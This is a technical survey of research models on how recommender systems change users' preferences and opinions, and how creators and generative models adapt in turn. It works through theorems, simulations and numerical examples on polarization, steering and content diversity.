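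The constants make the regret bound useless at realistic scales. The theorem requires $\eta$ to be at least $8/(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)$, which is 29 in the documentary example, and $s$ to be very large. With $T = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the largest value the paper allows for its unspecified constant, $s$ is about 400 million. Each recommendation then has a step size below one ten-millionth, so preferences would hardly move under any policy. The bound comes to about 12 billion, although the regret in 1,000 rounds can't exceed 1,000. It falls below the maximum possible regret only after more than 100 billion recommendations. The theorem establishes how regret grows in the very long run, and the evidence that the policy works sooner is a simulated example of 100 trials.

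### Learning preferences that change with every question

The policy needs the person's original preferences, which the recommender can only infer from reactions. Every recommendation that draws a reaction also changes the person's preferences. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the items shown so far span all dimensions, no other vector of original preferences close to the true one would produce the same reactions.

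If the reactions are free of noise and the recommender knows $\eta$, it can go beyond this local result and compute the starting vector exactly. After each item, the vector is divided by $\sqrt{1 + (2\eta + \eta^2)\,y_t^2}$, where $y_t$ is the reaction, so the recommender can undo each change in turn. For example, if someone at (0.6, 0.8) first sees an item at (1, 0), they react with 0.6, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the divisor is 1.037. Their reaction to a second item, at (0, 1), is 0.77. Multiplying by 1.037 recovers the original 0.80, whereas a recommender that assumed fixed tastes would record 0.77.

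When reactions are noisy, early ones are much more useful than later ones for estimating a person's original preferences. In the first example of this section, the original vector's weight in the person's preferences falls to 0.11 after 40 showings of the item, so undoing the changes at that point would multiply any error in a reaction by about nine. Dean and Morgenstern leave estimation from noisy reactions to future work. Their method also assumes that the recommender knows the update rule, but different people's preferences may change in different ways. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) found that preferences changed differently in heavy and light readers of comics.

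A later paper, *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Jedra and Dean, 2024), studies how a recommender can learn the way preferences change. It assumes that a person's preferences depend linearly on their previous value and on the item shown, and that the person's reaction depends on the product of preferences and item. The recommender knows neither relationship in advance and estimates both from one long record of $T$ randomly chosen recommendations. The error in its estimates falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a record four times as long halves the error. This guarantee covers only stable systems, in which the influence of old recommendations fades. It doesn't apply under biased assimilation, where an item's effect depends on the person's affinity for it and liking reinforces itself.

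Even with a known rule, it can be a mistake to estimate a person's preferences first and then act as if the estimate were true. This two-step approach is optimal for linear systems with ordinary measurements, a result engineers call the separation principle. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) proved that the principle fails when the action also determines what the controller can observe, as a recommendation does. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible controls, one of which carries a penalty and has no effect on the system but is the only one that reveals the system's state. A controller that treats its estimate as true never uses this control, so it never learns the state. A recommender would make the same mistake if it never showed an item it expected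 the person to dislike, even when the reaction would have revealed a lot about their preferences.

A controller that accounts for its own uncertainty when planning does better. In a simulated control task, it reduced the loss by close to 40%, partly by choosing actions that yield information. But guaranteeing even stability for such systems is an open problem, according to the tutorial by Sattar and colleagues. Lankireddy and colleagues found that even a bandit recommender that wrongly assumes fixed tastes can learn a population's preferences under certain conditions.

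*Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives learning algorithms for a platform whose users have an unobserved state that changes with what they consume. The platform still maximizes its own reward, which the paper compares with the reward from the best fixed sequence of items. That sequence is harder to match than the best single item, because the order in which people see items matters.

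### The same method as a steering tool

The randomized policy can target preferences other than the person's original ones. Dean and Morgenstern prove that preferences converge to $v$ for any suitable $v$, so a recommender that can hold preferences still can also move them. The table shows where the documentary viewer ends up as the recommender changes the share of history in the feed, with shrinking steps.

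| Share of history | Final distance from the start | Closeness to the start | Average affinity for the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0° | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 17° | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 27° | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 32° | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 37° | 0.80 | 1.00 |

By choosing the share of each item, the recommender can move the viewer to any point between nature and history with only two kinds of item. Even a 60/40 split moves the viewer almost halfway to the history documentaries. Average affinity never falls noticeably, so a platform that monitored only enjoyment would see no problem.

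Random recommendation isn't neutral in this model either. Carroll and colleagues use it as the baseline for judging a recommender's influence, but random draws from a catalogue steer people to the catalogue's dominant eigenvector or its opposite. If 60% of the documentaries are about history, uniform random selection moves the viewer's preferences 17 degrees towards history, even if nobody intends it.

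Other researchers design systems that steer users' preferences on purpose. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) describes a system that leads users to a target item or topic through a sequence of recommendations, as a remedy for filter bubbles. It ranks items by how likely the user is to interact with them and how much they help to reach the target, and it updates its model of the user after each interaction. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) lists advertising as another use for such systems and notes that most earlier work leaves unclear how to choose the targets. It chooses targets meant to give items fairer exposure. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) designs bandit algorithms to shape the preferences of a whole population, and its discussion of future work mentions a platform that balances advertising revenue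 against its popularity with users.

There is little evidence that these systems change people's preferences. *ProRL* (2026) trains such a system by reinforcement learning and measures success by how much a predictive model's estimate of a user's interest in the target rises when the recommended sequence is added to their history. The estimate can rise without any change in the person's actual interest.

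How best to steer depends on the assumed update rule. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, assume that a recommendation loses influence the further it lies from a person's opinion. If everyone starts at a neutral 0 and hears the same stance $u$ at every step, the population's opinion $x$ settles where

$$x = u\,e^{-\alpha(u-x)^2}$$

With $\alpha = 4$, a constant message at 0.7 brings everyone to 0.7. A message at 0.9 leaves them at about 0.05, because it is too far from their opinions for them to take seriously. The fastest way to move people to 1 is to give each person a sequence of messages that stays slightly ahead of their current opinion. By the formula, someone at 0 should first hear a stance of about 0.35. This resembles Hązła and colleagues' point about persuading someone through positions they already accept, but here people ignore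 distant messages instead of moving away from them.

Recommenders can also take account of their own influence in order to limit it. Chee and colleagues choose the policy that best balances clicks against harmful consumption once preferences have settled. On simulated users of a film service, initialized with real data, it beat the baselines on both counts. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, write the trade-off as a single cost. For one person with opinion $x$ on one topic and a recommendation $u$, the cost at each moment includes

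$$-w_E\,xu + w_P\,x^2 + w_D\,(x - x_{eq})^2 + w_X\,u^2$$

The terms reward engagement and penalize extreme opinions, strong recommendations, and departures from the opinion $x_{eq}$ that the person would hold without recommendations. For a given opinion $x$, the recommendation $u = w_E x/(2w_X)$ minimizes the sum of these terms at that moment. Substituting it gives $x^2$ the coefficient $w_P + w_D - w_E^2/(4w_X)$. If this is negative, a sufficiently extreme opinion always lowers the sum, so the recommender benefits from producing one. With the three penalty weights set to 1, the engagement weight must stay below $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.8, to avoid this. Above that limit, Mariano and Frasca construct cases in which the optimal recommendations let opinions grow without bound, and others in which no optimal recommendation exists. A penalty on manipulation therefore works only if it is large enough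 relative to the reward for engagement. Their design also assumes that the platform can observe everyone's opinions and knows exactly how they change.

Dean and Morgenstern's recommender has unusually direct control, because the person consumes every item it picks. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023) instead models a recommender that offers a menu, from which the person picks items with probability proportional to scores that depend on their past choices. If a menu pairs a history documentary that scores 0.9 with a nature documentary that scores 0.1, the person watches the nature documentary one time in ten. To steer this person towards nature documentaries, the recommender must first find items to offer alongside them that the person likes no better.

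## What changes when people also influence one another?

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, only recommended items change a person's preferences. On social media, people also hear from friends and accounts they follow, and one person's likes affect what the platform shows to others.

Models of how people influence one another mostly use one of two rules. Under averaging, which goes back to DeGroot, each person moves to a weighted average of their own opinion and the opinions of the people they listen to. Under bounded confidence, people average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own. Suppose someone at 0.2 hears opinions of 0.4 and −0.8 and gives equal weight to those and their own. Under averaging, they move to −0.07. Under bounded confidence with a limit of 0.45, they ignore the −0.8 and move to 0.3.

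The rule for how people influence one another limits the possible outcomes even without a recommender in the model. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, showed that averaging opinions cannot polarize a population, even if people listen almost only to others like themselves. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) reports that a bounded-confidence rule can lead to consensus, two opposed groups or many small ones, depending on the confidence limit.

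### A population linked by its likes

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, by Davidson and Ye, describes a feed of short videos like TikTok's. Its 500 users never talk to one another. They affect each other only because the recommender promotes videos that many users have recently liked. Each user has an opinion $x$ between −1 and 1 on one issue, such as vaccine safety, and the catalogue has $k$ stances spaced evenly over the same range. A user watches a fraction $w$ of a video with stance $z$, and their opinion then changes:

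$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5xz}}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \lambda\,[\,w z + (1-w)\,x_t\,] + (1-\lambda)\,x_0$$

The susceptibility $\lambda$ is 0.9 in the main runs, so one video can have a large effect. A user who starts at 0.3 watches 68% of a video at 0.5 and moves to 0.42. The same user watches 32% of a video at −0.5 but moves further, to 0.07.

The user can also like the video, dislike it or do neither. With $d = x - z$, the three choices have the payoffs

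$$\tfrac12(1+\cos 1.5d), \qquad \tfrac12(1-\cos 1.5d), \qquad \tfrac12(1-\cos 3d)$$

and the user picks one with probability proportional to $e^{9 \times \text{payoff}}$. In practice, users like about 97% of videos at a distance of 0.5, ignore nearly all at a distance of 1, and dislike nearly all at a distance of 2.

The recommender gives each stance a score for each user:

$$P = (1-\omega)\,\frac{A+B}{2} + \omega C$$

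$A$ is the share of showings that this user liked, and $B$ rises with the average fraction of a video that the user watched. $C$ is the stance's share of all users' likes over the last $\delta$ steps. The weight $\omega$ sets how much general popularity counts relative to personal fit. As in Kalimeris and colleagues' model, a softmax rule with parameter $\beta$ then picks the next video. At $\beta = 7$, a stance scoring 0.9 is about 16 times as likely to appear as one scoring 0.5.

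Davidson and Ye ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting, starting either from a population centred on neutral or from one already divided. They measured extremity by the average squared opinion and polarization by the average distance from the mean opinion.

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax parameter $\beta$, 2 to 20 | 21 stances, $\omega = 0.5$, $\delta = 5$ | From a neutral start, extremity rose by 69% and polarization by 34% at high $\beta$. From a divided start, both fell |
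| Number of stances $k$, 2 to 21 | $\beta = 7$, $\omega = 0.5$, $\delta = 5$ | With 2 stances, both rose sharply. With 3 to 9, both fell. With 11 or more, little changed |
| Popularity weight $\omega$, 0 to 1 | $\beta = 7$, 11 stances, $\delta = 5$ | Both rose when $\omega$ was below 0.5 and fell when it was above |

Opinions converged when one stance went viral, usually the neutral one. Users whose opinions are within about 0.7 of neutral like a neutral video more often than they ignore it, and they make up more than 90% of the neutral starting population. A stance that has all the recent likes gets $\omega$ from the popularity term, while a perfect personal match gets $1-\omega$ from the other term, so the popular stance scores higher when $\omega$ is above 0.5. This explains the threshold at $\omega = 0.5$, although Davidson and Ye leave an exact condition to future work. If the recommender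 counts only the last step's likes, it keeps recommending a stance that was popular early. A longer memory makes it harder for any stance to go viral.

Under the update rule, a user who sees only neutral videos ends with an opinion 18% as strong as the one they started with. If videos with stance 1 went viral instead and users saw nothing else, everyone would end between 0.8 and 1, even those who began at −1. Popularity-based recommendation therefore reduces polarization in this model whatever goes viral, but it reduces extremity only if the viral stance is mild. Davidson and Ye compare neutral viral content to the inoffensive memes and jokes that spread on real platforms. But a joke that takes no position on vaccines may not change opinions about vaccines.

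The effect on satisfaction is mixed. When neutral videos went viral, users liked more of what they saw but watched only about half of each video. With two extreme stances, both the like rate and the watch rate exceeded 90%. The watch rate for neutral videos is low partly because the formula makes everyone, even neutral users, watch exactly half of a neutral video. The recommender also counts likes across the whole population, so two camps can't easily have separate viral videos. Davidson and Ye acknowledge both limitations.

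### Separating before disagreeing

In *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026), users choose whom to follow, so the network changes along with their opinions. Each of the 500 users follows about 15 others and receives up to 10 recommended posts per step. Under a bounded confidence rule, users accept posts whose opinions are within 0.45 of their own and move some way towards the average of those posts. With some probability, a user also unfollows someone whose post they rejected and follows the author of a recommended post they accepted. Users either write a post expressing their own opinion or repost one they accepted.

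Zhao and colleagues compared two recommenders. The opinion-based one shows the posts closest to the user's opinion, and the link-based one shows posts by people who share the most contacts with the user. They ran 36 simulations for each of 1,024 combinations of settings. To tell whether segregation (how far people follow only those who agree with them) or polarization came first, they plotted segregation against polarization and measured the area under the path. This area is 1 if the network separates fully before opinions polarize, and 0 if opinions polarize fully first.

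Whether opinions polarize before the network segregates depends mainly on whether people change their minds faster than they change whom they follow (rewiring). With random recommendations and a rewiring probability of 0.025, opinions polarized first when users moved 5% of the way to the posts they accepted, and the network segregated first when they moved 0.5%. When influence and rewiring were about equally strong, opinion-based recommendation shifted the outcome towards the network segregating first. In some cases where influence was much stronger, it had the opposite effect.

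Without reposts, populations that segregated first almost always ended in consensus, but with reposts a significant proportion ended polarized. Among the populations that reached consensus, opinion-based recommendation tended to avoid a period of high polarization beforehand. Its main harm was at the level of individuals and small groups. In populations that segregated first, it made people replace the accounts they followed 32% earlier, relative to the time each simulation took to settle. It also produced 7% more closed triads, in which one person follows two others and one of those follows the other, than the link-based recommender, which favours such triangles by design.

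Zhao and colleagues did not measure user satisfaction. If satisfaction is measured by how close posts are to a user's opinion, the opinion-based recommender should do best at first, since it chooses the closest posts. They suggest using opinion-based recommendations early in a debate while discouraging reposts, then switching to link-based recommendations once groups have hardened, but they did not test this schedule on a platform.

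### Recommending what suits the neighbourhood

Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, use social ties to counter the recommender. Their users keep the people they listen to, and a user's opinion on a topic follows

$$u_{t+1} = (1-s)\,(a\,u_t + b\,c_t + f\,\bar u_t) + s\,u_0, \qquad a+b+f = 1$$

Here $c_t$ is the position of the recommended creator, $\bar u_t$ is the average opinion of the user's friends, and $s$ is the pull of the user's starting opinion. Creators also adapt to their audiences, as the next section explains.

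An ordinary recommender targets the user's own opinion, while the socially aware one targets the average opinion of everyone within $d$ steps of the user in the network, including the user. It then offers the five creators closest to that target, and the user picks one. If a user with opinion 0.6 has two friends with opinions 0.2 and −0.2, the ordinary recommender ($d = 0$) targets 0.6 and the socially aware one with $d = 1$ targets 0.2.

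The main simulation had 600 users, 50 creators and two topics, with about 11 connections per user, mostly to people with similar opinions. Schüepp and colleagues measured clustering by how much closer users were to their own group than to the nearest other group. With $d = 0$, users gathered in distinct clusters around creators. With $d = 6$, clustering fell, but satisfaction also fell significantly. With $d = 3$, clustering dropped sharply while satisfaction stayed high.

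The paper measures satisfaction as the negative of the average distance between a user's opinion and the content they consume, so recommending content away from the user's opinion lowers satisfaction almost by definition. In the example above, the content would be about 0.4 away. The paper shows the size of the loss only as curves. The measure also leaves out any value people might find in variety or in knowing what their friends think.

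The same comparison on a real friendship network of 4,039 Facebook users gave similar results, but the opinions were simulated. The test shows that the method works on a realistic pattern of friendships, but it does not show that real users would respond the same way.

### When ties soften the recommender's effect

Schüepp and colleagues prove that the network and the recommender have complementary influence, so strengthening one weakens the other. This follows because the weights sum to one, and any weight on friends must come from somewhere else. Whether friends keep a person from moving toward the recommended content depends on what the friends think. For example, when $s = 0.2$ and $a = 0.5$, a user who starts at 0.2, always sees a creator at 0.8, and has no friends ($b = 0.5$) settles at 0.60. If friends take 0.2 of that weight and stay at −0.1, the user settles at 0.36. If the friends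 have already moved to 0.8, the user again settles at 0.60, and friends at 1 would bring the user to 0.65.

Ties can also decide the outcome for a whole group, depending on where its members start. In the previous section, a constant message at 0.9 left neutral people at about 0.05 in the model by Grünter and colleagues. The same message moves anyone who starts above about 0.55 to 0.9, while everyone who starts below that ends up at about 0.05. At the same sensitivity, every message stronger than about 0.78 has two such outcomes. If half the population starts at 0.8 and half at 0, and they don't influence one another, the first half ends up at 0.9 and the second at 0.05. If everyone instead gives 90% of the weight to the group's average, which starts at 0.4, they all end up at 0.05. With the same weighting but three quarters starting at 0.8 and the rest at 0, the average starts at 0.6 and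 everyone ends up at 0.9.

Averaging only reduces differences between people, so it can't stop a population from drifting in one direction together. Mariano and Frasca add a penalty for showing neighbours different content to the cost described in the previous section, and this safeguard has the same limitation. With all penalty weights set to 1, two connected users won't be driven apart if the engagement weight is below about 4.9. The limit for driving them in the same direction is still 2.8, as for a single person, because matching recommendations incur no penalty.

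### What comes from the influence rule

Zhao et al. and Schüepp et al. both find that matching content to users' opinions encourages those opinions to separate, but they give social ties different roles. In Schüepp et al.'s model, ties are fixed and users are always drawn towards their friends' opinions, however distant. Zhao et al. let users ignore posts far from their own opinions and replace the people who write them, so users' ties soon show them mostly similar opinions, as the opinion-based recommender already does. Suppose a user at 0.6, whose neighbourhood averages 0, is recommended content at 0. Under the averaging rule, the user would gradually move towards it. With a confidence limit of 0.45, the user would ignore it because it is 0.6 away.

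Zhao and colleagues also calculated the average push on people holding each opinion, in populations that were randomly mixed, in agreement or divided. The push was nearly the same whether recommendations were random, link-based or opinion-based. In their model, the existing spread of opinions and the confidence limit determine which opinions people are drawn toward, while the recommender mainly affects how they reach them.

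*The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) shows that the effect of personalization depends on how a model assumes people influence one another. In reinforcement models, people who agree give each other new arguments and become more extreme, so personalization increases polarization. In rejection models, people become more alike when they agree and move away from those whose views are very distant. Personalization then reduces polarization because it prevents encounters between people with very distant views, and slightly milder users gradually make even the most extreme ones more moderate.

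*Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users* (2020) reports substantial empirical support for averaging and bounded confidence, but no definitive evidence that people move away from opposing views. This lack of evidence weakens the case that personalization protects against polarization, but it doesn't establish that personalization causes polarization. Keijzer and Mäs note that most support for reinforcement through arguments comes from offline experiments, and it is unclear whether people exchange such arguments in short online posts.

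## What happens when content creators adapt too?

Creators adapt to their audiences in the model by Schüepp and colleagues, as they do in reality. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) reports that musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment rules. When the catalogue is fixed, people's preferences converge on the items nearest to them, so a varied catalogue keeps the population varied, but this effect weakens if the items move too.

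Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* as the first in which recommendations change both users and creators.

### Two update rules

The model has $m$ users and $n$ creators. User $j$ has a preference vector $u_j$, and creator $i$ has an item vector $v_i$ that describes the creator's current content. All vectors have length one. At every step, a softmax recommender shows each user one creator, picking creator $i$ for user $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\, u_j \cdot v_i}$.

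The user then moves, and so does the creator. If $P$ stands for rescaling to length one and $J_i$ for the set of users who saw creator $i$, the two rules are

$$u_j \to P\big(u_j + \eta_u\, f(v_i,u_j)\, v_i\big), \qquad v_i \to P\Big(v_i + \frac{\eta_c}{|J_i|}\sum_{j \in J_i} g(u_j, v_i)\, u_j\Big)$$

The function $f$ has the same sign as the affinity and has absolute value at most 1. If $f$ equals the affinity, the first rule is Dean and Morgenstern's. $g$ is 1 if the user likes the creator's work and −1 if the user dislikes it. Creators therefore move towards viewers who like their work and away from viewers who don't, which makes sense if the platform pays for high average ratings.

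### Two users and two creators

Suppose the only topics are cooking and travel, so we can describe each vector by an angle between 0° (pure cooking) and 90° (pure travel). Cara starts at 10° and Dev at 80°. One creator makes cooking videos at 0° and the other makes travel videos at 90°. Let $\eta_u = 0.4$ and $\eta_c = 0.2$, and let $f$ be 1 for anything a user likes. With $\beta = 1$, the recommender at first shows Cara the travel creator 31% of the time. The table shows one possible run.

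| Step | What the recommender shows | Cara | Dev | Cooking creator | Travel creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10° | 80° | 0° | 90° |
| 1 | Each user's favourite | 7° | 83° | 2° | 88° |
| 2 | Each user's less favoured creator | 28° | 62° | 13° | 77° |
| 3 | The cooking creator to both | 23° | 49° | 18° | 77° |
| 4 | Each user's favourite | 22° | 57° | 19° | 73° |

In step 2, Cara's vector is (0.99, 0.12). Adding 0.4 times the travel creator's vector, (0.03, 1.00), gives (1.00, 0.52), and rescaling gives (0.89, 0.46), at an angle of 28°. The travel creator adds 0.2 times Cara's vector to their own and shifts 11° towards cooking.

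Each update places a vector between existing ones, so the range of angles containing all four vectors can shrink but never widen. It has shrunk from 90° to 54° in four steps. In step 4, Dev sees his favourite again and moves back towards travel, but the travel creator is no longer at 90°. If the recommender had always shown both users their favourites, each user and their favourite creator would have met and stopped moving, one pair at about 4° and the other at about 86°.

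If Dev had started at 260°, opposite his starting position in the table, he would have reached 237° after four steps, opposite his original endpoint of 57°. Everyone else's path would have been the same, because reversing a user's vector also reverses the sign of each of that user's reactions, and the two reversals cancel. The run would be heading toward two opposed camps instead of one shared taste.

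### The theorem and its proof

Lin and colleagues prove that one of these two endings is certain, from almost every starting state and for any number of topics, under these conditions:

- At every step, the recommender shows each creator to each user with probability at least some fixed $p_0 > 0$.
- Content that a user likes or dislikes at all has an effect of at least some minimum size, $|f| \ge L_f > 0$.
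- The update rates satisfy $\eta_u < \tfrac12$ and $0 < \eta_c \le \eta_u L_f/2$, so a creator never moves so fast that a user who likes them, and keeps seeing them, comes to dislike them.

All users and creators then eventually lie within any chosen distance $R$ of some vector $c$ or of its opposite, $-c$. If nobody is near $-c$, the outcome is consensus, which the paper treats as a special case of polarization.

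The proof first shows that the system cannot leave such a state. Everyone near $c$ stays there because they move either towards content they like, which is also near $c$, or away from content they dislike, which is near $-c$.

It then shows that some finite sequence of recommendations leads into the trap. With a single creator, showing that creator to everyone for $\frac{8}{3\eta_u L_f}\ln\frac{2m}{R^2}$ steps is enough, which is 40 steps for Cara and Dev if $R = 0.1$. With more creators, the proof is by induction. If all affinities are positive, one sequence gathers the users and all creators but the last. The recommender then shows the last creator to a single user until the two meet partway, gathers that user back in with the others, and repeats. With the rates in the example, each round leaves at most about two thirds of the gap, measured as one minus the affinity. Negative affinities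 need an extra step and the reversal trick from Dev's case.

The last step works like Jiang and colleagues' proof of weak degeneracy. A sequence of $T$ steps always has a probability of at least $p_0^{mT}$, so a random recommender eventually follows it.

This last bound gives almost no information about how long the process takes. Affinities lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax rule guarantees only $p_0 = e^{-2\beta}/n$. With 50 creators, 100 users and $\beta = 1$, the guaranteed probability of one prescribed step is about $10^{-257}$. Lin and colleagues leave the speed of convergence open, so the evidence that convergence matters within a realistic time comes from simulations.

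### What the simulations found

In their main simulation, Lin and colleagues placed 100 users and 50 creators at random positions in ten dimensions and ran the model for 1,000 steps, with $\beta = 1$ and both rates at 0.1. They repeated this 100 times. Nearly all runs converged, even though setting $f$ equal to the affinity violates the theorem's second condition and the rates violate the third.

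The "tendency to polarization" measures how far creators have merged by averaging $|v_i \cdot v_k|$ over all pairs of creators. It is 1 when every creator is at $c$ or $-c$, whether they form one camp or two. Fifty creators pointing in random directions in ten dimensions score about 0.27.

Random recommendation ($\beta = 0$) merged the creators fastest because it gives them all similar audiences, which pull them in similar directions. Stronger personalization slowed the merging, and faster updates by users or creators sped it up. Holding some of the numbers in each user's vector fixed, as age or gender would be, reduced the merging. Lin and colleagues suggest this as one reason why real platforms look less polarized than the theorem predicts.

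They also ran the model on MovieLens data, using the ratings to set the starting vectors and the update rules to compute every later change. Random recommendation again led to polarization faster than personalized recommendation. Like Kalimeris and colleagues' simulations, these runs don't test whether real people or creators change this way.

### Diversity measures that fail

Platforms such as Yahoo and Kuaishou, a Chinese video service, mix a little random traffic into their recommendations to learn about users or broaden what they see. This gives every creator a nonzero chance of being recommended to every user, which is the theorem's first condition, so mixing in random traffic guarantees a loss of variety in the long run.

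When the available content is fixed, by contrast, random recommendations make opinions less extreme. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example in which a user's opinion lies between 0 and 1 and the recommender shows content at whichever end is nearer, so opinions move to 0 or 1. If 20% of recommendations are instead drawn at random from the whole scale, opinions fluctuate around averages of 0.1 and 0.9, and a larger random share would bring those averages closer together. This works because the full range of content is always available. In the dual-influence model, random exposure also changes the creators, and the range they cover shrinks.

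A second common method adds a bonus for items that differ from those the user saw recently. Every creator still has some chance of reaching every user, so the theorem still applies. On the MovieLens data, a larger bonus increased both the average distance between creators and their tendency to polarization. Both can rise together because two equal camps at opposite poles have a high average distance, about 1.0 on a scale where full agreement is 0. A platform that tracked only average distance could therefore mistake polarization for diversity.

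### Why restricting recommendations can help

Lin and colleagues also model the retrieval stage, in which large platforms discard items that are unlikely to suit a user. Under their rule, top-$k$ truncation, each user can see only the $k$ creators with the highest affinity. They find a trade-off with 50 creators and $\beta = 1$.

| Creators each user can see | Variety within a user's feed | Average affinity for the feed | Tendency to polarization |
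|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The variety in the first row means little, because two equal, opposite camps would produce the same figures of 0.42 and 0.76 if users saw their own camp 88% of the time and the other camp 12%. In the last row, each user sees only one kind of content, but the creators as a whole are as varied as they would be at random starting positions.

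Truncation helps because it can make the chance of seeing a distant creator exactly zero. Suppose 50 creators have formed five groups of ten, and each user is in one of the groups. With $k = 10$, a user's ten best matches are all in that group, so no user is recommended a creator from another group. Lin and colleagues prove that, in general, stable states with $\lfloor n/k \rfloor$ groups exist, but not that the system reaches them.

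The cut also has to be large. With 2,000 creators on the MovieLens data and $\beta = 1$, showing users only the best-matching half of creators still gave a tendency to polarization of 0.90, and showing only the best-matching quarter gave 0.41. In the synthetic runs, excluding only creators the user would dislike (affinity below 0) led almost everyone to a single shared position, because users were then only attracted to creators and still saw very different ones. A cutoff at an affinity of 0.707, or 45 degrees, kept creators varied. But with random starting positions in ten dimensions, about 69% of users have no creator that close, so some of that variety may come from users and creators who were never matched.

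The protection also depends on the excluded probabilities staying at zero, so adding any steady random traffic to top-$k$ makes the theorem apply again. Lin and colleagues note that the common practice of showing new items to random users has the same effect, unless the platform can place a new item accurately from its content. Another limit is that nobody joins or leaves in the model, so a creator without viewers stays put and still counts towards variety, whereas a real one might quit.

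Whether truncation counts as a remedy also depends on what one wants to avoid. Schüepp and colleagues' creators move towards their audience's average opinion $a_t$ but remain tied to their starting position:

$$c_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)(e\,c_t + h\,a_t) + \gamma\, c_0, \qquad e + h = 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $e = h = 0.5$, a creator who starts at 0 and has an audience fixed at 0.6 settles at 0.4. In this model, too, closer matching keeps groups apart. But Schüepp and colleagues regard the separate clusters as the harm, while Lin and colleagues regard it as harmful when they disappear.

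In both models, creators move towards people who like their work. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them. A creator paid for such engagement would have reason to provoke viewers rather than please them, which neither model covers.

### Creators competing for fixed tastes

A separate line of work keeps users' tastes fixed and treats creators as competitors who plan ahead. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, each producer chooses one nonnegative item vector $q$ of any length. Its direction represents the genre, and its length $\|q\|$ represents the quality. Each user sees the item for which they have the highest affinity, and a producer's profit is the number of users won minus the cost $\|q\|^b$, with $b \ge 1$.

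The main question is whether producers specialize in different genres. Take two users, one who cares only about cooking and one who cares only about travel. An item that gives one of them a value of $a$ costs $a^b$. An item that gives both of them $a$ has length $\sqrt2\,a$, so it costs $2^{b/2}a^b$. Twice the audience is worth the extra cost only if $2^{b/2} \le 2$, which means $b \le 2$. This agrees with the exact result. For any number of producers, they can all settle on one mixed genre when $b$ is at most 2 and must specialize when it is higher. Specialization reduces competition within each genre, so producers can make a profit, while their profit with a single genre is always zero.

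In a related 2022 model by Hron and coauthors, creators have no production costs, but their content vectors can't be longer than one, and the recommender picks items with softmax probabilities instead of always picking the best one.

In Lin and colleagues' model, creators have no production costs and can't improve the quality of their content. The rule for how creators change averages over their viewers, so an audience of one moves a creator as much as an audience of a thousand. Jagadeesan and colleagues include costs, quality and audience size, but their users never change, and their method finds where competition settles but not how it gets there. In their model, the variety of content depends on production costs and on how much users differ. If recommendations also made users more alike, creators would have less reason to specialize, but neither model can show how far this would go.

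### When a generative model supplies the content

Generative AI makes content nearly free to produce, which changes how creators compete even if users' tastes stay fixed. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) models creators who can each make an item by hand at a cost, generate a random one for free, or do nothing. If supply matched demand exactly, every item would earn the same, and creators would save money by using AI. So some switch to AI, until the genres it produces most are crowded enough to pay less. The resulting mix no longer matches what users want. Chaimanowong proposes that platforms pay creators extra for high-value content, without having to detect which items are AI-made.

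*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also models changes in users' tastes. A generative model produces several samples, users pick the one they like best, and the next version trains on their picks. Meanwhile, users' shared preference vector drifts towards the average of what the model produces.

A case with two kinds of video, each with its own feature, shows the loop. Let $x$ be the share of the first kind in the model's output and $d$ the amount by which users prefer it. If users choose between two samples, the share of the first kind among the picks is

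$$x^2 + 2x(1-x)\,\sigma(\tau d)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ sets how consistently users pick what they prefer. The new share becomes the next $x$, and $d$ moves a fraction $\rho$ of the way to $2x - 1$. With $\tau = 2$ and $\rho = 0.2$, a start at $x = 0.55$ and $d = 0.10$ leads to a share of 57% after one round and 91% after nine. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". They prove that any item with distinct features takes over if it starts with enough of the output and users' preferences start close enough to it.

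Their remedy is to mix fixed reference data, such as human-made work, into every round of training. In the two-video case with balanced reference data, the output returns to an even split if reference data makes up at least a third of the training data. If it makes up only a fifth, one kind of video settles at 83% of the output. The general theorem guarantees a single stable outcome when there is enough reference data, but its worst-case constants are so large that at $\tau = 2$ it requires more than 99.9%.

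Wei and colleagues tested their results on image generators and on GPT-2, a small language model, but they did not test their assumption about how users' preferences drift. Their model represents all users with one preference vector, so it can describe a population whose tastes narrow together but not one that splits into groups with different tastes.

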